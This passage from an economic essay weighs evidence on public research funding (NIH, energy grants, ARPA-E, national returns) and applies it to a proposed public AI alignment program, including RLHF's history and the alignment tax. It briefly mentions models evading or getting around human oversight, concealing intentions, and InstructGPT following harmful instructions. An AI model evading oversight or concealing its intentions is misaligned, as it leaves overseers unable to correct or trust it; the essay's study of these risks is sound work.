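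Other inventors also have to be able to find out about the research. During World War II, the US patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, and it lifted most of them when the war ended. A separate study by Gross, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the orders slowed later inventions that would have built on the secret ones. Much wartime radar research did become public, because the scientists at MIT wrote it up after the war in a 28-volume series that any engineer could buy.

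Among the national laboratories, those affiliated with universities had about 2.6 times as much local spillover per dollar as those operated privately. Helper and colleagues suggest that habits of publication and the movement of staff were among the reasons. However, the government didn't assign operators at random. A university running a physics laboratory does different work from a company running weapons production, and that difference may account for much of the gap. Evidence from the science cities suggests that secrecy mostly keeps the benefits of research in one place rather than destroying them, at least while the scientists stay.

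Finally, firms may learn something from a mission program and still be unable to reuse it elsewhere. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Moon rocket, NASA told contractors to make every part right the first time instead of mass-producing parts with tolerable errors. That standard made sense for a rocket carrying astronauts, but it is expensive to apply to ordinary products such as radios. Integrated circuits were the exception because computer makers, like NASA, wanted reliable parts in large quantities.

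In alignment research, grants to university groups that publish their methods resemble the arrangements with larger spillovers, while the isolated government data centers that Hammond proposed resemble the secret ones. Hammond might still be right to want them, since a method for making a dangerous model behave is useful even if only the people who handle such models learn it, and publishing the details of how a model evaded its overseers could be harmful. But an advocate who proposes a closed facility for its security can't also promise the spillovers of an open one.

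### Should missions be a policy for growth?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is a leading advocate of using the Moon landing as a model for economic policy. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she argues that governments should shape markets instead of waiting to repair their failures. She wants them to choose a bold, measurable goal that requires many industries to cooperate, to pay for results, and to let many teams try different solutions. She thinks going to the Moon produced spillovers because it required solving new problems in many fields, including materials, computing and nutrition. Kantor and Whalley report two other reasons that supporters of this view give for expecting unusually high returns from Apollo: NASA coordinated research well, and scientists worked harder because they wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

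Mazzucato's case rests partly on spillovers, but she also wants missions for clean oceans, health and the climate because those goals matter. She thinks growth should have a direction that the public helps choose. Her ideas influenced the European Union, which adopted five missions in its research program for 2021 to 2027, including one for cancer and one for climate-neutral cities.

In 2021 she and Matteo Deleidi also tried to measure the economic effect, using American national statistics. They estimated that military research, which they treated as mission-oriented spending, raised GDP by far more than ordinary government spending. Unlike a comparison of counties, this approach can pick up benefits that spread across the whole country. But it shares a weakness with the Chase study, because the United States has had only a few large military buildups, and each came with wars, weapons orders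 and other upheavals that also affect GDP. Jens Boysen-Hogrefe published a replication in 2025, "Is the supermultiplier currently nil?"

Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula replied to Mazzucato in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), an essay collection they edited. They argue that officials seldom know which technologies will work, and that companies lobby to keep public money coming once they receive it. Supporters of a mission also tend to count what it produced without asking what the same engineers and capital would have done otherwise. The Moon landing was a technical problem with a clear solution, unlike most social problems, where people disagree about what would count as success.

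The productivity results support critics of mission programs on the space race. Any case they make against missions in general is weaker, because a collection of disappointing programs is as selective as NASA's collection of successful spinoffs. The wartime contracts were also a mission, with an official in Washington deciding what to fund, and they appear to have had substantial lasting benefits. Lobbying is a danger for an alignment program, because the companies that know most about the problem would be among its likely recipients.

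Economists had been warning against copying Apollo for some time. In 1966, while the space race was still on, Robert Fogel doubted that Apollo would produce much of commercial value. In 2012 the journal *Research Policy* published a special issue on what older missions could teach governments about problems such as climate change. Richard Nelson, who had written about basic research in 1959, introduced it with Dominique Foray and David Mowery. They thought the Manhattan and Apollo programs were poor models for such problems.

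Foray and his colleagues' main reason was that the government was the customer in both cases. It decided what to build, paid almost any price for it, and was finished once the technology had worked a single time. A low-carbon technology succeeds only if millions of households and companies in many countries use it, so it has to be cheap and suit their different circumstances, and people have to keep improving it for decades. Foray and his colleagues therefore favored decentralized programs that try several approaches and stay in close contact with users. They saw more to learn from agricultural and medical research, where the government had long paid for work that farmers, doctors and companies would use.

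Alignment research falls somewhere between the two. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a new method needs far fewer adopters than a heat pump does. But NASA flew its own rockets, whereas a government that funds an alignment method will usually depend on private developers to apply it, even though doing so takes more computing power or delays a product's release. Developers will also need to replace the method when it stops working on more capable models, so the program may never reach a point where its goal has been met for good.

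## Natural experiments on ordinary research funding

The Moon landings and wartime radar were unusual uses of research money. Civilian agencies more often give grants: scientists or small firms propose projects, reviewers score the proposals, and the agency funds the highest-scoring ones until its budget runs out. The Alignment Project works much more like this than like the Moon program. Grants are also easier to evaluate, because the applicants who narrowly miss funding in each round can serve as a comparison group.

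### Luck at the funding line

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds more research than any other organization. Drug companies often build on that research, but that doesn't show that the public money caused their inventions. After the success of Gleevec, a leukemia drug that blocks a signal inside cancer cells, NIH and the companies may both have put more money into research on cell signaling. Private patents would then follow public grants even if the grants contributed nothing to them.

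Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using a quirk in NIH's rules. Expert panels, each covering one kind of science, rank the applications they receive. Separate institutes, most of them responsible for a group of diseases, then fund the applications in their area in order of those ranks. A proposal's chances depend on its rank within its own panel, so two equally good proposals from different panels can fall on opposite sides of the funding cutoff.

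In the paper's simplified example, ten cancer proposals, each asking for $2 million, fall close to the National Cancer Institute's cutoff. Five are about cell signaling and five about tumor physiology, and the two groups have the same average scores. If chance decided which five proposals were funded, each group would get 2.5 grants, or $5 million, on average. Instead, cell signaling gets two grants and tumor physiology gets three, so cell signaling receives $1 million less than that average and tumor physiology $1 million more, for reasons unrelated to the promise of either area.

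Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls from the 25 applications on each side of every cutoff. Their data cover 153,076 grants made between 1980 and 2005, and patents up to 2012. The windfalls seem to be due to luck, because areas that had one did not get unusual amounts of money the year before or after, and among the grants just above the cutoff, better-ranked ones led to no more papers or patents than worse-ranked ones.

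The economists then counted private patents that cite research similar to what each area had funded, whether or not NIH had paid for the cited work. This method accounts for crowding out, because if NIH had only replaced research that companies would have done themselves, the companies' patents would cite different papers but would not increase in number.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more private patents, or one for every two or three grants, though the true number could be anywhere from roughly zero to five. A second calculation, which uses all changes in an area's funding instead of only those due to luck, gives 3.6 patents, with a range of about 2 to 5. This estimate is more precise, but it assumes that NIH had not guessed which areas would be productive. The two methods have different weaknesses and give similar answers, so the effect is probably not zero.

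About half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had paid to study. For example, a cancer institute might pay for a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and the results might help research on aging. The windfall method gives 2.2 patents for other diseases and 1.4 for the same disease, while the other method gives slightly more for the same disease than for others. Both pairs add up to more than the totals above, so the breakdown must count or weight some patents differently.

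Most of this influence seems to come through published papers. Azoulay and colleagues found that patents the grant recipients took out themselves accounted for a small fraction of the total effect.

Estimating the dollar value of patents is much harder. By one calculation, $10 million of grants produces $23.4 million in drug sales. That calculation gives each patent an eighth of the credit for a drug, because an approved drug has about eight patents on average. If every patent was indispensable, the figure would be $187 million. Both figures count sales, not profits, and leave out research that improves medical care without leading to a patent. Azoulay and colleagues declined to report a rate of return because it "might convey a false sense of confidence."

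### Small grants to energy firms

The US Department of Energy funds research at small companies in two phases. In the period the economist Sabrina Howell studied, Phase 1 paid up to $150,000 to test an idea, and Phase 2 paid up to about $1 million to develop it. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many awards the budget will cover, so they can't move a favored applicant above the cutoff. These rankings are hard to obtain. In a later report for the department, Howell (2019) thanked an official who "overcame substantial administrative hurdles" to provide access to data.

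A Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 percent. Each award was $150,000, so it took about $1.7 million in grants to produce one additional firm that attracted venture capital. Phase 1 awards also led to more patents and revenue. Phase 2 awards had much smaller effects, although they were several times larger.

A Phase 1 award seems more likely to help a firm by paying for a prototype, which shows investors whether the technology works, than by acting as a seal of approval, because the officials' rankings were poor predictors of which firms would succeed. The effect was also strongest for firms that had the most trouble raising money elsewhere. By Phase 2, it was often clear whether the technology worked, and many of the most promising firms had found private investors and didn't apply. Howell concluded that the department would get more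 from its budget by making more of the small early awards and fewer of the large later ones.

This is strong evidence of additionality but not of spillovers, because it shows only what the awards did for the firms that won them. Some of the venture capital those firms raised might otherwise have gone to their rivals.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, looked for effects beyond the firms that won grants. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these federal grants, and others don't. If the winners working on one technology happen to be in states that do, that technology gets more money than another for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Any additional patents in that technology and in related ones can then count as an effect of the money. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes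 an earlier version of the study, the economists identified the technologies the department was promoting by matching the wording of its calls for proposals to classes of patents. The method doesn't rely on citations, so it can pick up learning that goes uncited.

For every patent that the grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more. Inventors in the United States produced about 60 percent of these additional patents, and inventors abroad produced the rest. Many were in technologies quite different from the ones the department was trying to advance, much as patents resulting from NIH funding were often for diseases other than those the funding targeted.

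Counting patents overstates the benefit if some of them come from competitors trying to keep others out of a market. It also gives trivial inventions the same weight as important ones. Still, counting only the recipients' own patents would miss three-quarters of the total.

The results may not apply to small-business grants in general. Cohen et al. (2026) call the differences between agencies the program's "core design feature," because a health agency and a defense department want different things from small firms.

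### Seventy years of research budgets

A skeptic could make the same complaint about all of these studies, that results from one program may not represent government research as a whole. Clancy raises this point in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, a review of the research. The remedy is to study government research as a whole, much as Chase Econometrics tried to do for NASA's, but with many more budget changes and better reasons to think that they weren't responses to the economy.

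Fieldhouse and Mertens have done the most thorough study of this kind. They examined 257 large changes in the research budgets of five US agencies between 1947 and 2019, reading budget documents, congressional reports and newspaper stories about each. They excluded 46 that were reactions to the state of the economy, such as the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had causes such as Sputnik, the "war on cancer" or a new president's plans for the military. They then followed the economy for 15 years after each change, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research and the stock market.

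Productivity barely changed for several years after an increase in nondefense research funding, then rose slowly. An increase large enough to add 1 percent to the government's stock of research capital, which is the value of its past research spending after depreciation, left productivity about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. Patents and technical books increased before productivity did, as one would expect if the research caused the productivity gains.

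Some of the gain came from another source. State and local governments built more schools, roads and water systems in the years after nondefense research budgets rose, and these also make firms more productive. After subtracting an estimate of that effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a gain of about 0.11 percent to the research itself. The government's research capital has averaged about 6 percent of GDP, so 1 percent more of it costs 0.06 percent of GDP:

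*yearly return = extra output ÷ extra research capital = 0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8*

A dollar of research capital therefore adds about $1.80 to output each year. A more direct calculation gives $1.71, or a return of 171 percent. About 16 percent of the capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which leaves a net return of about 155 percent. With future gains discounted at 7 percent a year, each dollar spent on research produces $7.43. The similarity to the $7 that NASA's advocates used to quote is a coincidence, because Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated their return instead of assuming it.

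A return this far above what private investors earn should raise suspicion. One explanation is that investors pass it up because most of the gains go to other people. Basic research accounts for 34 cents of each federal nondefense research dollar, compared with 6 cents of each private one. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite Dyevre (2024), a study of patents and firms whose estimates imply that spillovers from government research are two to three times as large as those from private research.

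The 171 percent estimate also fits reasonably well with other estimates. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated that American research of all kinds, public and private, returns about 67 percent a year to society. Nondefense government research has been about 21 percent of the total, defense research 24 percent and private research 55 percent. If nondefense research returns 171 percent and defense research nothing, private research has to return about 56 percent to produce that average. A separate study of American firms by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the return to private research at 55 percent. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2026) develops this comparison further. The agreement makes 171 percent more plausible, though it partly depends on the assumption that defense research returns nothing.

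### How wide the uncertainty is

That assumption is convenient, but the data don't establish it. Productivity showed no lasting rise after increases in defense research, but the estimates vary so much that the true effect could be positive or negative. Defense agencies keep many results secret and spend most additional money on developing particular products. Civilian uses may also take more than 15 years to appear. The study is therefore good evidence that nondefense research raised productivity, but weak evidence that defense research didn't.

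Even for nondefense research, the range of 140 to 210 percent understates the uncertainty. It covers only the central estimates from different versions of the calculation, and the margin of error around each estimate is wider than that range, as the table shows.

| Version of the calculation | Yearly return | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 171% | 107% to 222% |
| Without changes in NASA's budget | 160% | 62% to 401% |
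| With a separate effect for defense research | 168% | 23% to 320% |
| With both changes | 684% | Too wide to measure |

NASA's budget changed more than any other civilian agency's, so removing it leaves much less variation to learn from. Fieldhouse and Mertens dismiss the 684 percent figure as unreliable. When they left out the years around the start of the space race, the effect of nondefense research was barely distinguishable from zero in some versions of their analysis. Their evidence therefore depends partly on the same episode that misled Chase. However, their main result hardly changes when they exclude NASA, whereas Chase's method relied entirely on that episode.

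The finding in *The Returns to Government R&D* doesn't contradict Kantor and Whalley's, because a comparison of counties can't detect benefits that reach the whole country equally. But its estimate of 171 percent isn't settled. An earlier version of the paper reported a range of 150 to 300 percent.

Publicly funded research also benefits other countries. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, give a rough estimate that the world gains twice as much from American nondefense research as the United States does. Much of the foreign gain is in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. These countries can read the published science, buy machines that incorporate it, and sometimes skip a generation of technology. Together with Myers and Lanahan's finding that 40 percent of spillover patents were abroad, this weakens the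 case that funding research gives a country an edge over others. A smaller economy such as Britain's would probably keep a smaller share of the gains than the United States does, because more of the firms able to use a new idea are abroad.

### When the money goes into pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of any increase in funding therefore goes to people who would have been doing research anyway.

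Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $100,000 each, and the government adds $10 million. If nobody new can join the field, everyone gets a 10 percent raise and the amount of research stays the same. Companies that receive no public money have to match the raise to keep their staff, so their research budgets buy less. Goolsbee found that federal spending raised scientists' pay, particularly in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

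This is a serious objection to any study that measures research by spending. It is a weaker objection to studies that measure results. If the NIH's money had only raised pay, the number of patents would not have increased. The money could still have drawn researchers away from other areas, but Azoulay and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that private research elsewhere had fallen.

The supply of researchers does eventually grow in response to funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that after a funding increase that added 1 percent to government research capital, the number of researchers grew by up to 0.5 percent over the next three to eight years. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose only after seven or eight years. Goolsbee's warning matters most for a large, sudden program in a small field, and alignment research is already short of experienced people.

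### Papers that companies don't use

Arrow's case for public research assumes that anyone can use a published result. Ashish Arora and colleagues tested that assumption on established American companies in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023). They divided what universities produce into published knowledge, people with doctorates, and inventions. To estimate causal effects, they used changes in agencies' research budgets that resulted from who sat on the congressional committees controlling those budgets.

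More published knowledge in a company's field had little or no effect on the company's own research. More graduates led to more innovation because companies hired them. More university inventions led companies to do less research of their own, perhaps because they could buy the inventions or because startups were using them to compete.

This seems to conflict with the NIH study, in which most of the influence ran through papers. The difference is probably partly because drug development depends unusually heavily on published biology, while Arora and colleagues looked at companies of all kinds. They also left out startups, which may use academic work the most. And a patent that cites a paper doesn't prove that the inventor learned from it, since applicants also cite papers for legal reasons.

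AI companies employ many people who came from universities and still read the literature, so they may be more like drug companies than like the average manufacturer. But the finding is a reason not to assume that publishing a paper is enough for a grant to influence companies. It also suggests that an alignment program could influence companies more through the people it trains than through the research it publishes.

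### A civilian DARPA

Rosenblatt and others want an agency modeled on DARPA to fund alignment research. The United States has already applied that model to energy research through the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which made its first awards in 2009. Like DARPA, ARPA-E lets program managers choose risky projects and stop the ones that aren't working.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Anna Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) examines 25 clean-energy startups that the agency, known as ARPA-E, funded in 2010. It compares them with rejected applicants, startups funded by a related government program, and other clean-energy startups. The ARPA-E startups produced more patents than any of the other groups and did better as businesses than the rejected applicants. But they were no more likely than other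 clean-energy startups to raise venture capital, survive, or reach a sale or stock market listing.

This is weaker evidence than Howell's. ARPA-E's managers chose the companies because they looked inventive, so they might have patented more even without the money, and the sample was only 25 companies. The lack of a business advantage may also reflect bad timing, since investors lost interest in clean energy in the early 2010s. Still, an agency could plausibly be good at finding inventions and have little influence over whether anyone buys them.

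### What carries over to alignment research

These studies are much better evidence for public research than NASA's spinoff lists or impact reports, because they include the grants that produced nothing. The most convincing results come from open civilian research, which strengthens the case for making an alignment program open and civilian.

Howell's results favor small early grants for untested ideas, which Rosenblatt also proposes. Alignment projects can be cheap to try at a small scale. But the firms in Howell's study had private investors waiting for the outcome of the test. If an alignment method works but has no buyer, someone will also have to fund the expensive later stage.

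Research funded for one purpose often proves useful for another, but this is less clearly welcome in alignment research. NIH can be pleased when cancer funding helps people with diabetes. Alignment research may instead help make AI systems more capable, which some of its sponsors would count as a harm. An economist would count the same result as a spillover and, if it raised productivity, as a benefit.

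In the national data, productivity gains become clear only 8 to 15 years after Congress votes for the money. Only about 20 percent of NIH grants from the early 1980s led to a paper that a patent cited within ten years, although grants from the early 1990s were on course for nearly 40 percent. Software spreads faster than drugs, so alignment methods might have effects much sooner. But advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't rely on these studies to show that the spending will pay for itself by then.

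Patents would be a poor way to look for the effects of alignment research, because alignment researchers mostly release papers and code, and an AI company can adopt a training method without citing anyone. National statistics couldn't show the effect of one program either, because it would be too small. By the main estimate of Fieldhouse and Mertens, $100 million of research capital adds $171 million a year to an economy that produces around $30 trillion, or less than a thousandth of one percent.

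### Average returns don't favor one field

Publicly funded alignment research may earn a high return, as other public research has, but the 171 percent figure gives no reason to choose alignment over other public research.

Suppose a government has $100 million to give to research on alignment, batteries or malaria, and all it knows about the spillovers is the average. It should then expect the same $171 million a year from each, so the choice depends on how much it wants safer AI, cheaper batteries or fewer deaths from malaria.

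If the money comes out of other research, the average return can count against the program. Suppose alignment research returns 120 percent a year and the research it replaces would have returned 171 percent. Moving $100 million to alignment would then cost the economy $51 million a year. The move could still be right if it makes AI less dangerous, but its sponsors couldn't claim growth as a benefit.

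Averages also hide large differences between fields. Within 15 years, more than 60 percent of grants from NIH's infectious disease institute had led to research that a patent cited, compared with about 20 percent of grants from its mental health institute. Azoulay and colleagues caution against using this gap to judge which institute spends its money better, because some diseases are harder to treat and some research is further from a product. Still, the NIH average would be a poor guide to what a mental health researcher should expect.

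The 171 percent is also an average across research since the Second World War, most of it in space, medicine, energy and basic science, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that future returns could differ. Alignment research barely existed as a field for most of those years. Its returns could be higher than the average because so many people now use the systems it studies, or lower because companies already pay for the most useful parts. Studies of other fields can't show which, so an advocate who expects more growth from alignment than from other research needs evidence from alignment itself.

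## Evidence on spillovers from alignment research itself

The leading AI companies train their models with some version of RLHF, which helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. RLHF is the best-known spillover from alignment research, and Rosenblatt builds his case around it. But no public program produced RLHF, so it is not a strong argument for a public alignment program.

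### Who paid for RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward, which a programmer normally has to define in advance. That is difficult for tasks that people can recognize but not easily define, such as a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the programmer's score with people's opinions. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score:

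*chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. In each comparison, a person watched two short clips of the robot and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices to score the robot's behavior, and the difference between two clips' scores gave the predicted chance that a person would prefer one to the other. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. The robot then practiced against the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what it did.

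Christiano and colleagues justified the work by citing recent concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values. Their other reason was that they expected the method to let reinforcement learning handle many more tasks, so RLHF was both alignment and capabilities research from the start. Rosenblatt's description of RLHF as a way to make models less toxic fits the later work on language models better than it fits this early work on robots and video games.

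Five of the six authors gave addresses at OpenAI or DeepMind. They thanked both companies for their support and mentioned no government grant.

Public money had reached the field earlier. Christiano and colleagues say their way of collecting feedback closely follows that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who worked at Oregon State University, a public university. Their paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), describes a program that shows an expert pairs of short runs and asks which is better, although the experts in the experiments were simulated. The basic approach came from Riad Akrour and colleagues in France's public research system. At the University of Texas at Austin, Knox and Stone described a way for people to train a program by rewarding it as it worked, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A short Robohub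 profile, *Brad Knox*, lists Knox as a National Science Foundation graduate research fellow.

The publicly funded part of RLHF's history is a spillover from ordinary computer science to alignment, so it supports funding computer science broadly. The academics who did this work weren't trying to make powerful AI safe. Knox and Stone, for instance, wanted to let people who couldn't program teach a machine tasks they knew.

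RLHF would probably have arrived without the 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, though perhaps later. The National Science Foundation's repository of research it has supported includes a paper by MacGlashan and others (2017) on learning from human feedback. The US Army Research Laboratory worked with the University of Texas on Deep TAMER, an extension of Knox and Stone's method, according to Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning*. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers added scale, since earlier methods had worked only on much simpler tasks. They deserve credit for the years they saved, but nobody has estimated how many.

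### What RLHF did for GPT-3

The clearest measurements of RLHF's effect on a commercial language model are dated, because they concern GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts. OpenAI used these examples and rankings to train a version called InstructGPT.

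The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had not helped to train the model had similar preferences. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3.

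Part of this gain was available without RLHF. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions, InstructGPT's share of wins against it fell from 85 to 71 percent. Other researchers were already training models on collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, then compared the resulting models and InstructGPT with a model trained only to imitate the contractors' example answers. InstructGPT beat that model 73 percent of the time, while the other two beat it 27 and 30 percent of the time. RLHF was much better than the alternatives on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to pay for it.

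RLHF also initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training removed most of the loss, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 in translation and on two of the reading tests.

InstructGPT's safety results were less impressive than its appeal to customers. In one set of tasks, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and many more when asked for toxic text. It showed no less social bias. The researchers thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

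OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, since few people would have wanted to talk to a model that responded to their questions with more questions. It also helped that ChatGPT was free and had a simple chat window.

### Does the alignment tax still exist?

Early research at Anthropic suggested that the alignment tax depended on model size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues tested models with and without a long prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one test, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On another test, with a different format, it slightly lowered scores at every size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human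 Feedback* (2022) reports the same pattern for RLHF. Small models did worse on many tests after RLHF, while the two large ones did better when given no examples and as well as before when given some. RLHF also made models that had already been trained on code better at programming.

These results raised hopes that the tax would disappear as models grew. But a year later, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), one of the papers on Rosenblatt's list, found a substantial tax that increased as the model earned more reward.

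Recent measurements are mixed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests a method with adjustable strength on two open models. The table compares the models' scores at strengths 0 and 2.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
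| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

Both models became more truthful, but Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics and Llama only about 2. The researchers call the loss of reasoning ability slight, which is true only of Llama. Using the same method and tests, they could have reported a small or a large loss depending on which model they chose.

Recent work on the tax has focused mostly on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues, the safety training data that made a reasoning model safer also caused a greater loss of general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this result and adds that the available remedies reduce the loss but do not fully remove it. The survey also defines the tax as a loss that safety training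 "will inevitably" cause, so its definition assumes that the loss is unavoidable instead of leaving that open to testing.

Later work suggests that some of the loss comes from the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this loss to the examples of safe reasoning, which usually come from people or a different model. The model in training has to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning as well as learn to be safe. The paper proposes rewriting the examples to match the model's own way of reasoning. Other groups have had some success with shorter examples, or have kept the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training.

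*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey from June, concludes that the size of the tax depends on how researchers train and test the model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall. That seems right, and the definition of the tax matters too. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. A method that improved reasoning would also score zero, so this measure can't detect the benefit that Rosenblatt promises.

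Most of these papers propose a remedy, so the researchers had reason to study cases in which the tax was large. The papers also mostly measure how well a model refuses harmful requests or gives answers people like. Nobody yet knows how large the tax would be for making a model reliably honest with people who can't check its work.

### Are the other examples alignment research?

Rosenblatt's ten papers look different in light of what the researchers were trying to achieve. In a sample of six, two clearly set out to control how a model behaves. One is Aligner, which uses a small model to correct a larger one's answers. The other is on Feature Guided Activation Additions, a technique that changes a model's behavior by adjusting the signals inside it. The paper also found that pushing these signals harder damaged the model's general abilities, which is an alignment tax.

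*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* examines how to limit the performance loss that RLHF can cause. Averaging only the lower layers of the model from before and after RLHF improved both the reward and performance on language tasks compared with ordinary RLHF. This doesn't show that the result was better than the model before any alignment work.

Two more are performance research. In "Critique Fine-Tuning," models learn mathematics by criticizing wrong solutions, and in "Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking," a model plans trips and meetings by generating many candidate plans and improving the best ones. Neither project would have had a result to report without higher scores. The sixth, "Step-KTO," rewards a model for correct steps in a mathematical argument as well as for a correct final answer. It could count as either, because a model that gets the right answer through bad reasoning is less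 reliable and harder to oversee.

Three of the six papers are therefore mainly alignment research, or four if "Step-KTO" counts. Two of them report or assume a tax. Rosenblatt is right that techniques move easily between the two fields, but this makes it harder to credit alignment research with the benefits.

Better capabilities don't seem to bring alignment automatically. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested two Microsoft models trained for reasoning, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Both did well on reasoning tests, but they did significantly worse on safety tasks than a model trained to reason about safety. Improving capabilities is therefore not a reliable way to achieve alignment, and research aimed at safety is still needed.

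### When a better product is a harm

People who agree about all of these measurements can still disagree about whether a capability gain counts in the program's favor.

One argument that commercial spillovers from alignment research improve safety is that they encourage adoption. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers might not use a technique with a high alignment tax, because they would have a reason to choose more capable but less aligned models. An alignment method has to be used to protect anyone. If it also improves the product, companies will adopt it without a law or a subsidy, as they did with RLHF.

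The counterargument is that methods that make AI more useful attract customers and investment, which pay for larger models. Dangerously powerful systems may then arrive before anyone has learned to control them. Rosenblatt accepts the related point that more capable models have more ways to get around human oversight.

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a future AI system will cause a disaster. A new method would reduce that chance by 1 percentage point, but it would also make AI so profitable that the system arrives a year earlier. The net effect is:

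*net reduction in danger = reduction from the method − (years lost × reduction from each year of preparation)*

If another year of preparation would have reduced the danger by half a point, the method still reduces it by half a point overall, but if the year would have reduced it by 2 points, the method increases it by 1 point. People who expect researchers to learn mainly by working with the latest models will think the lost year matters little, while those who think the hard problems need slow theoretical work will think it matters a lot. Neither number can be measured at present.

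How much alignment research sped up AI depends on what would have happened without it, and so do its benefits. If another company would have developed RLHF six months later, then the 2017 paper sped up AI by at most about six months, and it gets credit for only six months of better products. An advocate can't consistently credit alignment researchers with the whole chatbot industry and also say that it would have grown just as fast without them.

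Some alignment work has a much smaller effect on capabilities. Testing whether a model conceals its intentions may help its developer fix a fault, but it doesn't make the model better at programming. A funder who worries about acceleration could choose such projects, but would give up most of the economic spillovers.

### Trust and use

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that a lack of trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption. The UK government's promise depends on that being true.

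Surveys do show a lack of trust. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66 percent used AI with some regularity, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen while use had risen.

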